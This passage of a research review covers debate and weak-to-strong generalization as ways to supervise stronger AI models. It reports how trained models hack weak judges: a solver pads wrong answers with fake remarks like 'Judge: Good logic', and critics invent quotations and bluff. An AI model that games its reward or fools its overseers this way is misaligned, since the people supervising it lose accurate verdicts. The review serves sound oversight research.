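An obvious fix, making the agents disagree, has drawbacks. Irving and colleagues wanted to let them agree, partly so that training would not reward an agent for deceiving people. The researchers who rebuilt the task also object, on practical grounds, that it is hard to tell whether two free-form answers really differ.

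They recommend having the opponent name its class last. The opponent will then name whatever class the judge ranks highest, so the proposer avoids a loss only if its class comes top, and every cell matters to both players. This prevented the collapse, but the rule was not better overall. With the claim hidden, it scored 87.8% in two-turn debates, against 92.3% for the simpler critic-only rule. The three rules scored too similarly to tell apart when the claim was visible.

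### When the judge learns the wrong quantity

The second failure came from training judges to output one number, the probability that the proposer's claim was correct. Selection accuracy fell to between 9.8% and 10.3% for ten of the thirteen judges, which is about chance for ten classes, and the best of the other three reached only 20.4%. Training loss still fell steadily, so it did not reveal the failure.

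A likely explanation is that the judge can do well at this task without making the proposer any more honest. Suppose the proposer's claims are guesses, right one time in ten. A judge that gives every claim a probability of 10% is perfectly calibrated. Its average loss is 0.33, less than half the 0.69 it would get by always answering 50%. But it scores the true class no higher than a false one, so it doesn't reward the proposer for making true claims instead of guessing. A judge that must divide its probability among all ten classes can't reduce its loss by giving every claim a low probability.

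The researchers advise training the judge to produce the output the protocol is meant to provide, which in this game is a probability for each possible answer. For a language model judge without special training, they suggest asking how likely each debater's answer is to be correct instead of who won.

This is harder when the possible answers don't fit on a short list. For example, a competition problem may have a thousand possible answers, and an open question has no fixed number. The judge could rate only the debaters' answers before giving its own, and reinforcement learning could then reward it when its own answer is correct. The researchers haven't tested this, and they think it needs more theoretical work.

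## Training a strong model with a weak judge as the reward

The agents in the rebuilt pixel game search for their moves from scratch on each image, so they learn nothing from one image to the next. But when a language model is trained on a judge's verdicts, what it learns on one problem affects its answers to others. If a confident tone sways the judge on one problem, training makes the model more likely to use that tone on all of them.

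The usual method is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). A model attempts each problem several times, a judge model scores the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the first model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. After enough training, the first model learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly, including answers the judge scores highly by mistake.

Training is a harder test than running debates between fixed models because it rewards the model for finding the judge's weak points, which a fixed debater finds mostly by accident. The recent studies mainly report selection accuracy, which here means the share of problems the trained model solves.

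### What happens without an opponent

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. A frozen judge read each solution without seeing the correct answer, and its verdict was the reward. Wang tried 12 pairings of model and judge. Averaged over repeated runs, accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 points in any of them, although the judges accepted more and more of the answers. These are three of the results for the smaller model after 150 training steps:

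| Judge | Model's accuracy, before and after | Answers the judge accepts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1B | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |

When the larger model was rewarded for correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judge's reward was the problem for that model. The smaller model made no clear progress with either reward. Answers that fool a judge can look ordinary. The 7B judge accepted one that is correct until the last step, which adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31 instead of 41.

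Kenton and colleagues write that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it rewards. Wang's results suggest that the judge's own quality also matters, regardless of the gap in strength between judge and model. Wang counts a judge as fooled once it accepts about half of the wrong answers it would originally have rejected. The 0.5B model fooled a 3B judge, six times its size, in about 26 steps, while the 1.5B model took about 90 steps to fool a 7B judge, about five times its size. Twelve pairings, only one of which had a judge smaller than the model, are too few to separate the effect of the judge's quality from that of the gap. But they show that a judge several times larger than the model can still be easy to exploit.

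### The first debates used for training

Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an early attempt. Two copies of a Claude 2-class model argued for different answers to a question about a story the judge could not read. Each copy wrote one argument without seeing the other's, and its reward was the judge's logit for its answer minus the logit for the rival answer. The judge was trained at the same time on the correct answers.

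Over 50 steps, judge accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. These figures pool debaters of every strength, so the gain seems to come from training the judge. Stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate.

Arnesen and colleagues separated the two effects by training the debaters and keeping the judge fixed. Their judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts, and their debaters were copies of the much smaller Llama 3 8B. Debate training raised judge accuracy by 4 points. The trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than before, while trained consultants quoted 70% fewer and repeated themselves. The debaters' success transferred to a different judge, GPT-4o, much better than the consultants' did. This suggests that the consultants had learned tricks suited to one judge.

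Most of the benefit of debate came from seeing both sides argued, and the debaters' replies to each other added little. The judge was right 68% of the time with a single consultant, 75% after reading two consultants who had argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches, and 77% after a debate. The judge was more capable than the debaters and lacked only the story, so the experiment tested an information gap.

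A protocol with good theoretical guarantees may still train poorly. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained two copies of a 1B model in prover-estimator debate, the protocol designed to deal with obfuscated arguments. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information. Much larger models checked the final claims, so the result provides little evidence about weak judges, and a 1B model may be too small for the task.

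### Competition mathematics with a frozen judge

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported the strongest evidence so far that an opponent reduces reward hacking during training. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The judge was a frozen copy of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They compared three protocols:

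- **Solution only.** Alice writes a solution, and the judge decides whether her final answer is correct.
- **Solution and critique.** Bob reads the solution and criticises it before the judge decides.
- **Solution, critique and rebuttal.** Alice also gets to answer Bob's criticism.

In a further run, a program checked Alice's answer against the correct one, which gives an approximate ceiling.

The judge votes eight times on each transcript. If six votes favour Alice, Alice's reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25. The same model plays both roles with different instructions and is trained on both. Each player can reason privately at length, but the judge and the other player see only the final text.

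Bob is used only in training, so Kenton and colleagues write in a companion post that they don't mind if he lies, as long as Alice's solutions improve. At the start, Alice solved slightly fewer problems than the judge could solve by itself, but she overtook it after a little training, so the capability gap in this experiment developed during training.

### Measuring reward hacking

If the reward rises while accuracy falls, the judge is being fooled. To track the judge directly, Kenton and colleagues use the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC), which measures how closely the judge's verdicts follow the truth:

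MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, and FN is the number it rejects. TN is the number of wrong solutions it rejects, and FP is the number it accepts. The MCC is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one whose verdicts have nothing to do with the truth. Here are three invented judges, each with 70 correct and 30 wrong solutions to assess:

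| Judge | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Alice's average reward | Judge accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 65 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 0.75 | 85% | 0.63 |
| Fooled by Alice | 69 of 70 | 28 of 30 | 0.97 | 71% | 0.14 |
| Fooled by Bob | 14 of 70 | 1 of 30 | 0.15 | 43% | 0.21 |

The second judge's accuracy of 71% is only one point higher than it would get by accepting everything. Its MCC is low because it can barely distinguish what it should accept from what it should reject. The third judge makes the opposite mistake, rejecting too much, and its MCC is also low. Kenton and colleagues count a falling MCC as reward hacking, whichever player causes it.

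### What the opponent prevented

When Alice trained alone, her reward kept rising, but the judge's MCC fell steadily and her accuracy peaked early and then declined. About 90% of her solutions contained remarks impersonating the judge or Bob by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

In one problem from late in this run, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile, one at a time and in order, and the secretary always types the top letter. By lunchtime the secretary has typed letter 8, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. Alice reasoned that any subset of the first seven letters could still be on the pile, which gives 2⁷ = 128 subsets. She assumed that letter 9 would then arrive and the secretary would type it first, so each subset would give one order.

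But the secretary could also have typed letter 9 before lunch, or received it after typing some of the remaining letters. If k of the first seven letters remain at lunch, there are k + 2 possible orders, and the total over all 128 subsets is 704. Alice padded her answer of 128 with remarks such as "Bob can't find flaws" and "Judge: Good logic". The judge repeated her argument approvingly and ruled in her favour.

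With Bob present, the judge's MCC held steady for much longer, and Alice's accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of declining. These were the highest accuracies on problems held back from training:

| Source of the reward | Peak selection accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge, solution and critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered 45% of the gap, counting from Alice's peak without an opponent.

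Kenton and colleagues put more weight on the fact that performance did not decline than on the two-point gain. As in the pixel game, a developer without correct answers would not know when to stop training Alice alone, but with debate could train past the peak and lose little performance.

The statistics are less certain than they look. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher, but they acknowledge that this figure is too confident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They also pooled four debate runs that had different word limits and instructions, and compared them with three runs of Alice alone and only one run with correct answers as the reward.

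The debate runs also used a learning rate four times lower, to keep training stable, and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Some of the delay in reward hacking could therefore come from slower learning. A solution-only run with the same learning rate and number of solutions would help separate this effect from Bob's.

Two simpler remedies did worse than the solution-only baseline. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster reward hacking. Making Alice write short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy, and she later exploited the judge more severely.

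### Tricks spread more easily than mathematics

Exploiting the judge's errors also seems to generalise more easily than mathematical skill. When the reward was based on correct answers, Alice earned much more on the training problems than on new ones. This gap was much smaller when the reward came from the judge. Training on only a fifth of the problems widened the gap sharply with correct answers but only a little with the judge.

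Kenton and colleagues suggest that a phrase that persuades the judge may work on any problem, while a mathematical technique helps only with some. If so, a few exploitable problems in a large training set could teach a model a trick that it then uses on every problem. The model could therefore earn similar rewards on training problems and new ones without having learned the task.

### A weaker judge and a third speech

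To weaken the judge, the experimenters turned off its private reasoning and limited its answers to fewer than 50 words. It could then hardly solve problems by itself and had to rely more on the players. Alice alone fooled it quickly. A critique slowed the decline in its MCC, and a rebuttal slowed it further. Accuracy was lowest with Alice alone, higher with a critique, and highest with a rebuttal, when it nearly matched that of the stronger judge with only a critique.

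This is some of the best evidence in these experiments that more rounds can help a limited judge. With the stronger judge, the critique alone had already kept the judge reliable, and the rebuttal made no difference.

With the weaker judge, Bob often invented quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claimed that she had misread the problem. Alice's rebuttals used bold type, capital letters and accusations. The judge still focused more on the mathematics when it had read the rebuttal. Alice's reply may cancel out some of Bob's bluffing, although Kenton and colleagues did not test that explanation directly.

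They also told Alice to give a convincing wrong answer. Her accuracy started much lower, but she soon learned from the reward to ignore the instruction, and her peak accuracy was close to normal with or without Bob. This shows that training can override a bad instruction. It is weaker evidence about a model that has learned deceptive habits of its own, and Kenton and colleagues call the test fairly mild.

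### What Bob learns, and why he needs a word limit

One set of instructions told Bob to be honest and confirm correct solutions, and another told him to present the strongest case against Alice. Early in training he often conceded that Alice was right, but later he rarely did. By the end he behaved the same way under both sets of instructions, because he received more reward whenever the judge ruled against her.

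Some of Bob's criticism was sound. In one problem, Alice had to minimise an expression subject to a constraint, and her answer relied on a cubic equation having three positive roots. Bob pointed out in a few sentences that the equation has only one real root at the value she had chosen, and the judge ruled against her. In other debates he quibbled about wording, such as whether the problem meant real or complex numbers.

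Bob won nearly every debate when his critiques had no length limit. They kept getting longer, and the judge tended to believe long ones. Kenton and colleagues report that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. They restored the balance by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalizing Bob for exceeding the limit. At 150 words, Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated, but Alice's accuracy held up.

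A subtle mistake may take more than 150 words to explain, so the limits could stop a player from exposing it. The main result also depends on these limits, which the experimenters found by trial and error, using correct answers to check what worked. Kenton and colleagues now expect debate training to end in judge hacking unless something restrains the players. Carro and colleagues propose using several judges, which might make it harder to exploit the quirks of any one judge, but researchers have hardly tested this.

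Bob also had trouble persuading the judge of the truth. In a separate experiment, the researchers froze Alice and rewarded Bob for classifying her solutions correctly, which he learned to do reasonably well. When they rewarded him for getting the judge to classify them correctly, he improved only slowly. The judge's verdicts may have been too hard to change, or too noisy to learn from.

The scoring rule could be part of the difficulty. The judge has to decide whether Alice's final answer is right, and a flawed argument can still lead to a right answer. Even after Bob exposes a flaw, the judge may have to solve the problem itself, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

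### When the solutions improve and the verdicts get worse

Another 2026 study, by Wells and colleagues, used a similar design and found much more judge hacking. Kenton and colleagues compare their own results with it. Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B on the harder problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. In the shorter protocol, a proposer gave a solution and a critic replied. The longer one added a rebuttal and a final speech by the critic.

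The proposer's accuracy rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both debate protocols led to higher final accuracy than training without a critic and lower accuracy than training on correct answers, as the researchers had hoped. But in the longer protocol, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, whether or not it had found a mistake. It also learned to praise the solution in its first speech and attack it in its last speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same behaviors appeared more slowly when the judge was another copy of Qwen3-30B.

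The proposer could keep improving because training compares several attempts at the same problem, so progress depends on how much more reward a correct attempt earns than a wrong one. In the invented example above, the judge fooled by Bob accepts 20% of correct solutions and 3% of wrong ones, a difference of 17 percentage points. The judge fooled by Alice accepts 99% and 93%, a difference of 6 points. The first judge therefore provides a better training signal, even though most of its verdicts are wrong.

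*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* argues that accepting a wrong solution teaches the model that bad reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. A harsh judge can therefore be less harmful than a gullible one. But if the critic wins every time, correct and wrong solutions earn the same reward and the proposer has nothing to learn from. This may have happened to Alice when Bob had no word limit.

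### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies differ in several ways at once:

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model in training | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or Qwen3-30B |
| Problems | Hard for the model at the start | Mostly within its ability at the start |
| Private reasoning | Long | At most 768 tokens |
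| Restraint on the critic | 50 to 150 words | No comparable word limit |
| Repetition | Three solution-only runs, four debate runs | One random seed |
| Judge during debate training | Stayed reliable for much longer | Rejected more correct solutions |

Kenton and colleagues emphasise the choice of problems. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of MATH, and they think Wells and colleagues cut its reasoning short for this reason, to leave room for improvement. Some of the later gain might then come from learning to work within 768 tokens rather than from learning to solve harder problems. Easy problems may also encourage empty criticism, because when nearly every solution is correct, a critic seldom finds a real mistake and can otherwise win only by persuading the judge of a false one.

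Game balance seems at least as important. When Kenton and colleagues let Bob write freely, he also dominated the game, so both teams saw an unconstrained critic exploit the judge. In the longer protocol of Wells and colleagues, the critic also had the advantage of speaking last. The two teams therefore disagree partly about whether a word limit is a reasonable part of the protocol or a patch for one particular trick.

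One seed isn't enough to tell how much the results would vary between training runs. Wells and colleagues also worked harder on the instructions for debate than on those for the version without a critic, which may have favored debate. Neither study varied one factor at a time. An obvious next experiment is to run the Qwen models on harder problems, with and without a limit on the critic's speeches.

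### Whether the critic needs training too

Training runs are expensive, so *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) compared protocols by imitating training instead. It generated many speeches and picked those the judge preferred. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution, and in some tests 20 rebuttals to each critique. With rebuttals, each question took more than 50,000 speeches and cost about $500.

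Best-of-n selection draws n solutions at random from the pool, with replacement, and keeps the one the judge rates highest. If there are N solutions in the pool and r is a solution's rank, counting up from the worst, its chance of selection is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of being selected when n is 1 and an 18% chance when n is 10. Raising n therefore increases the optimisation pressure on the judge, as the strength setting does in the pixel game. A separate setting does the same for the critic, whose critiques are ranked by how much they lower the judge's rating of a solution.

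On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's verdict alone made the chosen solutions more convincing but less often correct. Adding a critic prevented this, but choosing the strongest of ten critiques instead of a random one made no measurable difference to accuracy. A rebuttal helped on programming problems and grid puzzles but hurt on formal proofs. A follow-up comment on the post found that extra critiques help mostly because averaging over several gives a steadier verdict. Selecting the most damaging critique adds little in most settings.

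The strongest critique is also not always accurate. One programming problem concerns a random walk from the centre of a star-shaped network. For a star with two tips, the submitted program gives 6 as the average number of steps to visit both. A weak critique gave the same wrong answer and left the program with a 59% chance of winning. A stronger critique gave the answer as 4 and described the program as wrong, which reduced its chance to zero. Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample. The program does fail on this input, but the judge reached that verdict because of a wrong calculation. The correct answer is 5: one step to the first tip, one step back, and three more on average to reach the other.

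In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, however, Alice did no better when trained against frozen critics than without a critic. They concluded that the critic, Bob, has to train alongside her.

The two findings may be compatible. Best-of-n selection can pick only from solutions the model would have written anyway, and it treats each question separately. A model in training can discover a trick, possibly one that a frozen critic never learns to expose, and then use it on every problem. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't capture this. Its debaters also had no private reasoning, so critics often raised false objections before they found a real one. Until someone runs full training with both frozen and learning critics on the same problems, best-of-n results are more useful for ruling out bad protocols than for deciding whether the critic needs to learn.

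## Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

When a weak judge rewards a strong model, the model can learn what fools the judge. A second family of toy problems removes that opportunity by having the weak supervisor label a fixed set of examples, then training the strong model on those labels. There is no debate, and the supervisor never sees the strong model's answers. The experiment tests whether the strong model learns the intended task or copies the supervisor's mistakes.

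Burns and colleagues introduced this design for language models in 2023. They call the strong model the *student* and use the term *weak-to-strong generalization* for cases where the student outperforms the supervisor whose labels it learned from.

### Three training runs

Each experiment starts with a small and a large language model that have learned to predict text but have had no training on the task. Fine-tuning means training such a model further on a smaller set of examples. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues split the training data in half and fine-tune three models:

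1. **Weak supervisor.** The small model learns from the correct answers to the first half, then labels the second half.
2. **Strong student.** The large model learns from the supervisor's labels.
3. **Strong ceiling.** Another copy of the large model learns from correct answers.

They then score all three on separate test questions. If the supervisor gets 70 out of 100 yes-or-no questions right, the student 80 and the ceiling model 90, the PGR is 10/20, or 0.5.

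The student might reach 80 by agreeing with 68 of the supervisor's 70 right answers and 18 of its 30 wrong ones. It would then have corrected 12 of the supervisor's mistakes and made two of its own. A student that imitated the supervisor perfectly would score 70 and have a PGR of 0.

### Language tasks, chess and reward models

The models all belonged to the GPT-4 family, which is also long outdated now, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest.

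| Task | What the model predicts | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Yes-or-no answers about ethics, common sense, sentiment and other subjects | More than 20% even across wide gaps, often more than 50% for the largest students | A confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | The best first move | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, up to more than 40% across small gaps | Intermediate models |
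| Reward modelling | Which of two ChatGPT replies a person preferred | About 10%, almost never more than 20% | Extra training on the text of the conversations |

Plain fine-tuning of GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. Adding the confidence loss raised this to nearly 80%, bringing the student close to GPT-3.5's performance. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, Burns and colleagues report a median recovery of about 25% without the confidence loss and nearly 80% with it.

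On chess puzzles, larger students recovered less of the gap. Burns and colleagues therefore tried bootstrapping, in which the smallest model labels puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labels new puzzles for the next, and so on. With two intermediate models, accuracy kept rising with the size of the final student. Bootstrapping helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all in reward modelling.

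The chess results also show a weakness of PGR. Some students with very weak supervisors played worse than the same model without fine-tuning, because the model had already seen many chess games in pretraining. PGR can still be positive in such cases, since it measures improvement from the supervisor's score. Experimenters should therefore also test the strong model before training it on the weak labels.

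The poor result in reward modelling matters because RLHF depends on reward models. Training the student on the text of the conversations, without the human preferences, raised PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points. Stopping the training at the best moment as well brought PGR to 30–40%, but finding that moment required the correct answers. No method worked well on all three tasks. (Anthropic later had AI agents search for better ones.)

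### The confidence loss

A *loss* is a number that training tries to reduce. Plain fine-tuning uses the cross-entropy between the student's probability p that the answer is yes and a target y:

CE(p, y) = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

This is smallest when p equals y, so using the supervisor's probability as the target trains the student to imitate it. The confidence loss adds a second target:

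L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂ₜ(x))

- **f(x)** is the student's probability that the answer to question x is yes.
- **f_w(x)** is the weak supervisor's probability.
- **f̂ₜ(x)** is the student's own prediction turned into a firm answer: 1 if f(x) is above a threshold t, and 0 otherwise.
- **α** sets how much weight the student's own answer gets.

The first term pulls the student towards the supervisor, and the second pushes it further in the direction it already leans. Together they give the target (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂ₜ(x). Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, which a threshold of 0.5 rounds up to 1. Plain fine-tuning would pull the student down towards 0.3. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student can keep disagreeing.

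Burns and colleagues raise α gradually from zero over the first fifth of training, so the student learns from the supervisor before its own answers count for much. It ends at 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. They set t so that half the examples in each batch count as "yes". This relies on the datasets having about as many yes answers as no answers, which an experimenter might not know about a new task. The balancing made little difference in most cases but helped significantly in a few.

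The loss worked best when the student was much stronger than the supervisor, and it slightly lowered the performance of smaller students. It made students copy fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, but it also reinforces the student's existing predictions, right or wrong.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, repeated the language experiments with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. The student outperformed the supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. The standard runs included the confidence loss, but it may have contributed little. Training with it beat plain fine-tuning on 16 of the datasets, but the average difference could be due to chance (p = 0.135). Burns and colleagues also saw little benefit at roughly these model sizes, so this finding doesn't contradict their result for larger students.

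EleutherAI tried several other changes, such as having the student relabel its training data and then training a fresh copy on the new labels, but none helped consistently. The basic effect therefore replicates better than the methods for strengthening it.

### How a student can beat its teacher

Burns and colleagues suggest that a large pretrained model already represents many of the tasks people care about, so the labels only have to indicate which task the trainer wants. Labels that are mostly right may be enough. The supervisor's mistakes come from its own limitations, and they may be harder for the student to learn than the task itself.

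Random mistakes are the easiest to overcome. Suppose a random 30% of the labels are wrong. A student that can't predict the mistakes minimizes its loss by giving the true answer a probability of 70%. If it then picks the more likely answer, it is always right, although its teacher was right only 70% of the time. But if the wrong labels all belong to the longest questions, the student can learn to answer long questions wrongly.

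Burns and colleagues tested whether it matters which labels are wrong, keeping the number of errors the same. In one experiment, the supervisor and student were simple classifiers, and the supervisor used a subset of the student's inputs, so the student could reproduce it exactly. The student hardly improved on the supervisor, but when random errors replaced the supervisor's errors, the student was much more accurate than its labels.

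Another test made the supervisor's labels trivial for language models to imitate by including its verdict in each prompt, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The student's improvement over its supervisor therefore depends on the supervisor being hard to imitate, which may not hold for future models that are good at predicting people. In the experiments without these verdicts in the prompt, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did.

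Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) turn this intuition into a theorem in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. For example, a supervisor might label eight of ten paraphrases of a favourable film review as positive and two as negative. A student that treats paraphrases alike has to give all ten the same label. Training favours "positive" because it conflicts with two of the supervisor's labels rather than eight, so the student corrects both mistakes. The theorem requires wrongly labelled examples to have many correctly labelled neighbours, and the student to give most neighbours the same answer.

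Lang and colleagues also show how a student can fail. Suppose the supervisor is two rules that label a text positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can match every label by relying on those two words, and it learns nothing else. A simple classifier built on a pretrained model's sentence representations does better than the rules, and reasonably well on texts that contain neither word.

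### AlexNet as the teacher

The version of this experiment closest to the MNIST task also uses a weak image classifier. AlexNet, a 2012 network, labelled ImageNet photographs. The students were two DINO models, which had learned to represent images without seeing any labels. Burns and colleagues left these representations unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on top. They used 40,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing.

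| Student | AlexNet's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

The second student has a lower PGR because it had a larger performance gap to recover, but it is more accurate, so someone choosing a model to use would prefer it.

Unlike the MNIST judge, AlexNet receives the whole image, and its accuracy never changes, so all the improvement is in the student. The experiment also partly addresses the worry that GPT-4's pretraining data may have included questions and answers similar to those in the language experiments. It does so because the DINO models were pretrained without class labels.

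### What pretraining contributes

If the student's existing knowledge explains the effect, a student with little pretraining shouldn't show it. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 154 copies of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at different points during pretraining. Supervisors with about a billion parameters labelled which of two replies was more helpful or more harmless.

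The student failed to outperform its supervisor for roughly the first 15 copies of Pythia but succeeded for later ones, where its accuracy eventually levelled off and fluctuated. The results correlated strongly with how well a linear classifier could detect the relevant concept in the model's internal activity. This correlation is less surprising given that the student was itself a linear layer on top of an otherwise frozen model.

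Yao and colleagues also analyse a mathematical model in which learning means finding a direction in a space with many dimensions. A random starting direction is almost at right angles to the correct one, so training makes no progress even with correct labels. Pretraining provides a start close enough for weak labels to help. Their proof guarantees success only if the start is within a certain angle of the correct direction, which ranges from 0.6 to 6.1 degrees depending on the function being learned. In simulations, students succeeded from up to about 50 degrees away.

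Yao and colleagues conclude that pretraining is necessary for weak-to-strong generalization in large language models, but they accept that it can occur without pretraining in other learning systems. For example, *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies networks whose features are random and whose strength depends only on their width. For one class of target functions, the student's error can shrink as the square of the teacher's, so that when the teacher's error falls by a factor of 10, the student's falls by a factor of 100. With other targets or stopping times, the improvement can be smaller or disappear.

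### Why more labels can make the student worse

From a Bayesian point of view, it is puzzling that the effect occurs. Suppose a student assigns probabilities to two hypotheses. One is that each label is the true answer with a 30% chance of error, and the other is that each label is exactly what this supervisor would say. The second predicts every label perfectly, so each new label multiplies the odds in its favour by about 1.84 on average. If the starting odds were a million to one in favour of the first hypothesis, the student would switch to the second after about 23 labels. If they were 10¹⁰⁰ to one, it would switch after fewer than 400.

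EleutherAI compares the student's existing knowledge to a Bayesian prior that favours the true task, while the labels are better evidence for the supervisor's rules of thumb. Thousands of labels would probably outweigh such a prior, so the students must also find the supervisor's mistakes hard to represent or learn. This is plausible because a larger network doesn't automatically contain a copy of every smaller one. But given enough labels, a sufficiently capable student should learn to imitate its supervisor.

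Burns and colleagues agree that with unlimited data, plain fine-tuning should make the student imitate the weak model perfectly, giving a performance gap recovered (PGR) of zero. When the gap between the two models was wide, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. On language tasks, stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points.

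Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) saw the same limit in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, where they trained student language models to match the predictions of teacher models. Some students outperformed their teachers, but only with a limited amount of data from the teacher. With more data, their performance approached the teachers'.

In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) explain how a shortage of labels can help. In their first model, teacher and student use the same kind of linear regression, and both train to completion. The student outperforms the teacher only if the number of labels falls within a certain range, or in some cases one of two separate ranges. The student misses the real pattern if it has too few labels, and also learns the teacher's noise if it has too many.

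In the second model, the student has more features than the teacher, and whichever is scarcer, labels or features, determines how much of the teacher's error the student avoids. If labels are scarce, adding too many labels removes the student's advantage, but if features are scarce, more labels help. A developer without correct answers would struggle to tell which case applied.

The kind of error the teacher makes also matters. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) separates the teacher's error into variance, which comes from which training data it happened to get, and bias, which is systematic. When variance dominates, a suitably trained student can always improve faster than its teacher as the data grows. Removing bias requires more specific conditions.

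### When the labels are systematically wrong

Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, study a student that can already behave in several ways, for instance by adopting different personas. The weak labels show which persona the trainer wants, but their content is worse than the student could produce. The paper compares three ways of using them:

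- **Train on the labels directly.** The student learns the persona but also learns the weak model's worse answers.
- **Refine the labels first.** The strong model reads the weak examples and writes new answers, which then serve as training data. The content improves, but the strong model remains partly unsure which persona the examples illustrate, so some answers use the wrong one.
- **Identify the behaviour.** The trainer separates the strong model's own outputs by persona and uses the weak labels only to choose between them.

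Within this framework, Somerstep and colleagues prove that the first two methods leave an error that no amount of data removes, while an idealised form of the third converges on the right answer. An experiment with GPT-4o-mini and four weaker models followed the same pattern. Direct training lowered accuracy, refinement preserved accuracy but transferred the persona incompletely, and identification did well on both accuracy and persona transfer. Identification suits personas, which are fairly easy to tell apart, but it is less clear how to sort a model's outputs into correct and incorrect mathematical reasoning.

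Training GPT-3.5-Turbo directly on weaker models' written solutions to school math problems also failed to improve its reasoning. Most of the successes described above come from tasks with a short list of possible answers. A written solution gives the strong model much more to imitate, including the weak model's faulty steps, which may partly explain the difference.

A supervisor may also have to label data unlike the data it learned from. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) finds that plain training on those labels rarely recovers as much of the strong model's ability as it does when the two datasets match. People would face a similar problem if they had to judge unfamiliar kinds of work.

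### Weak labels compared with debate

Debate tries to make the supervisor's verdicts more accurate, whereas training on weak labels measures how far the student can improve on the verdicts as they are. Unlike a judged debate, it tests whether a strong model can do well on questions that its supervisor gets wrong and would still get wrong after hearing an explanation.

A judged debate tests how well the supervisor can judge a system that is trying to influence it. With weak labels, the supervisor finishes labelling before the student begins training, so the student gains nothing by being persuasive. Burns and colleagues trained reward models on weak labels but did not train an assistant to maximise the reward models' scores, which they list as an open problem. A reward model that recovers most of the performance gap on ordinary examples could still make errors that an assistant would learn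 to exploit.

Debate also gives the supervisor something to check, which training on weak labels does not. In the example with 100 questions, the student disagrees with its supervisor on 14 and is right on 12 of those, but the supervisor cannot tell which 12. EleutherAI concludes that someone would have to verify that a model had generalised as intended, using a more reliable source of truth than ordinary human supervision.

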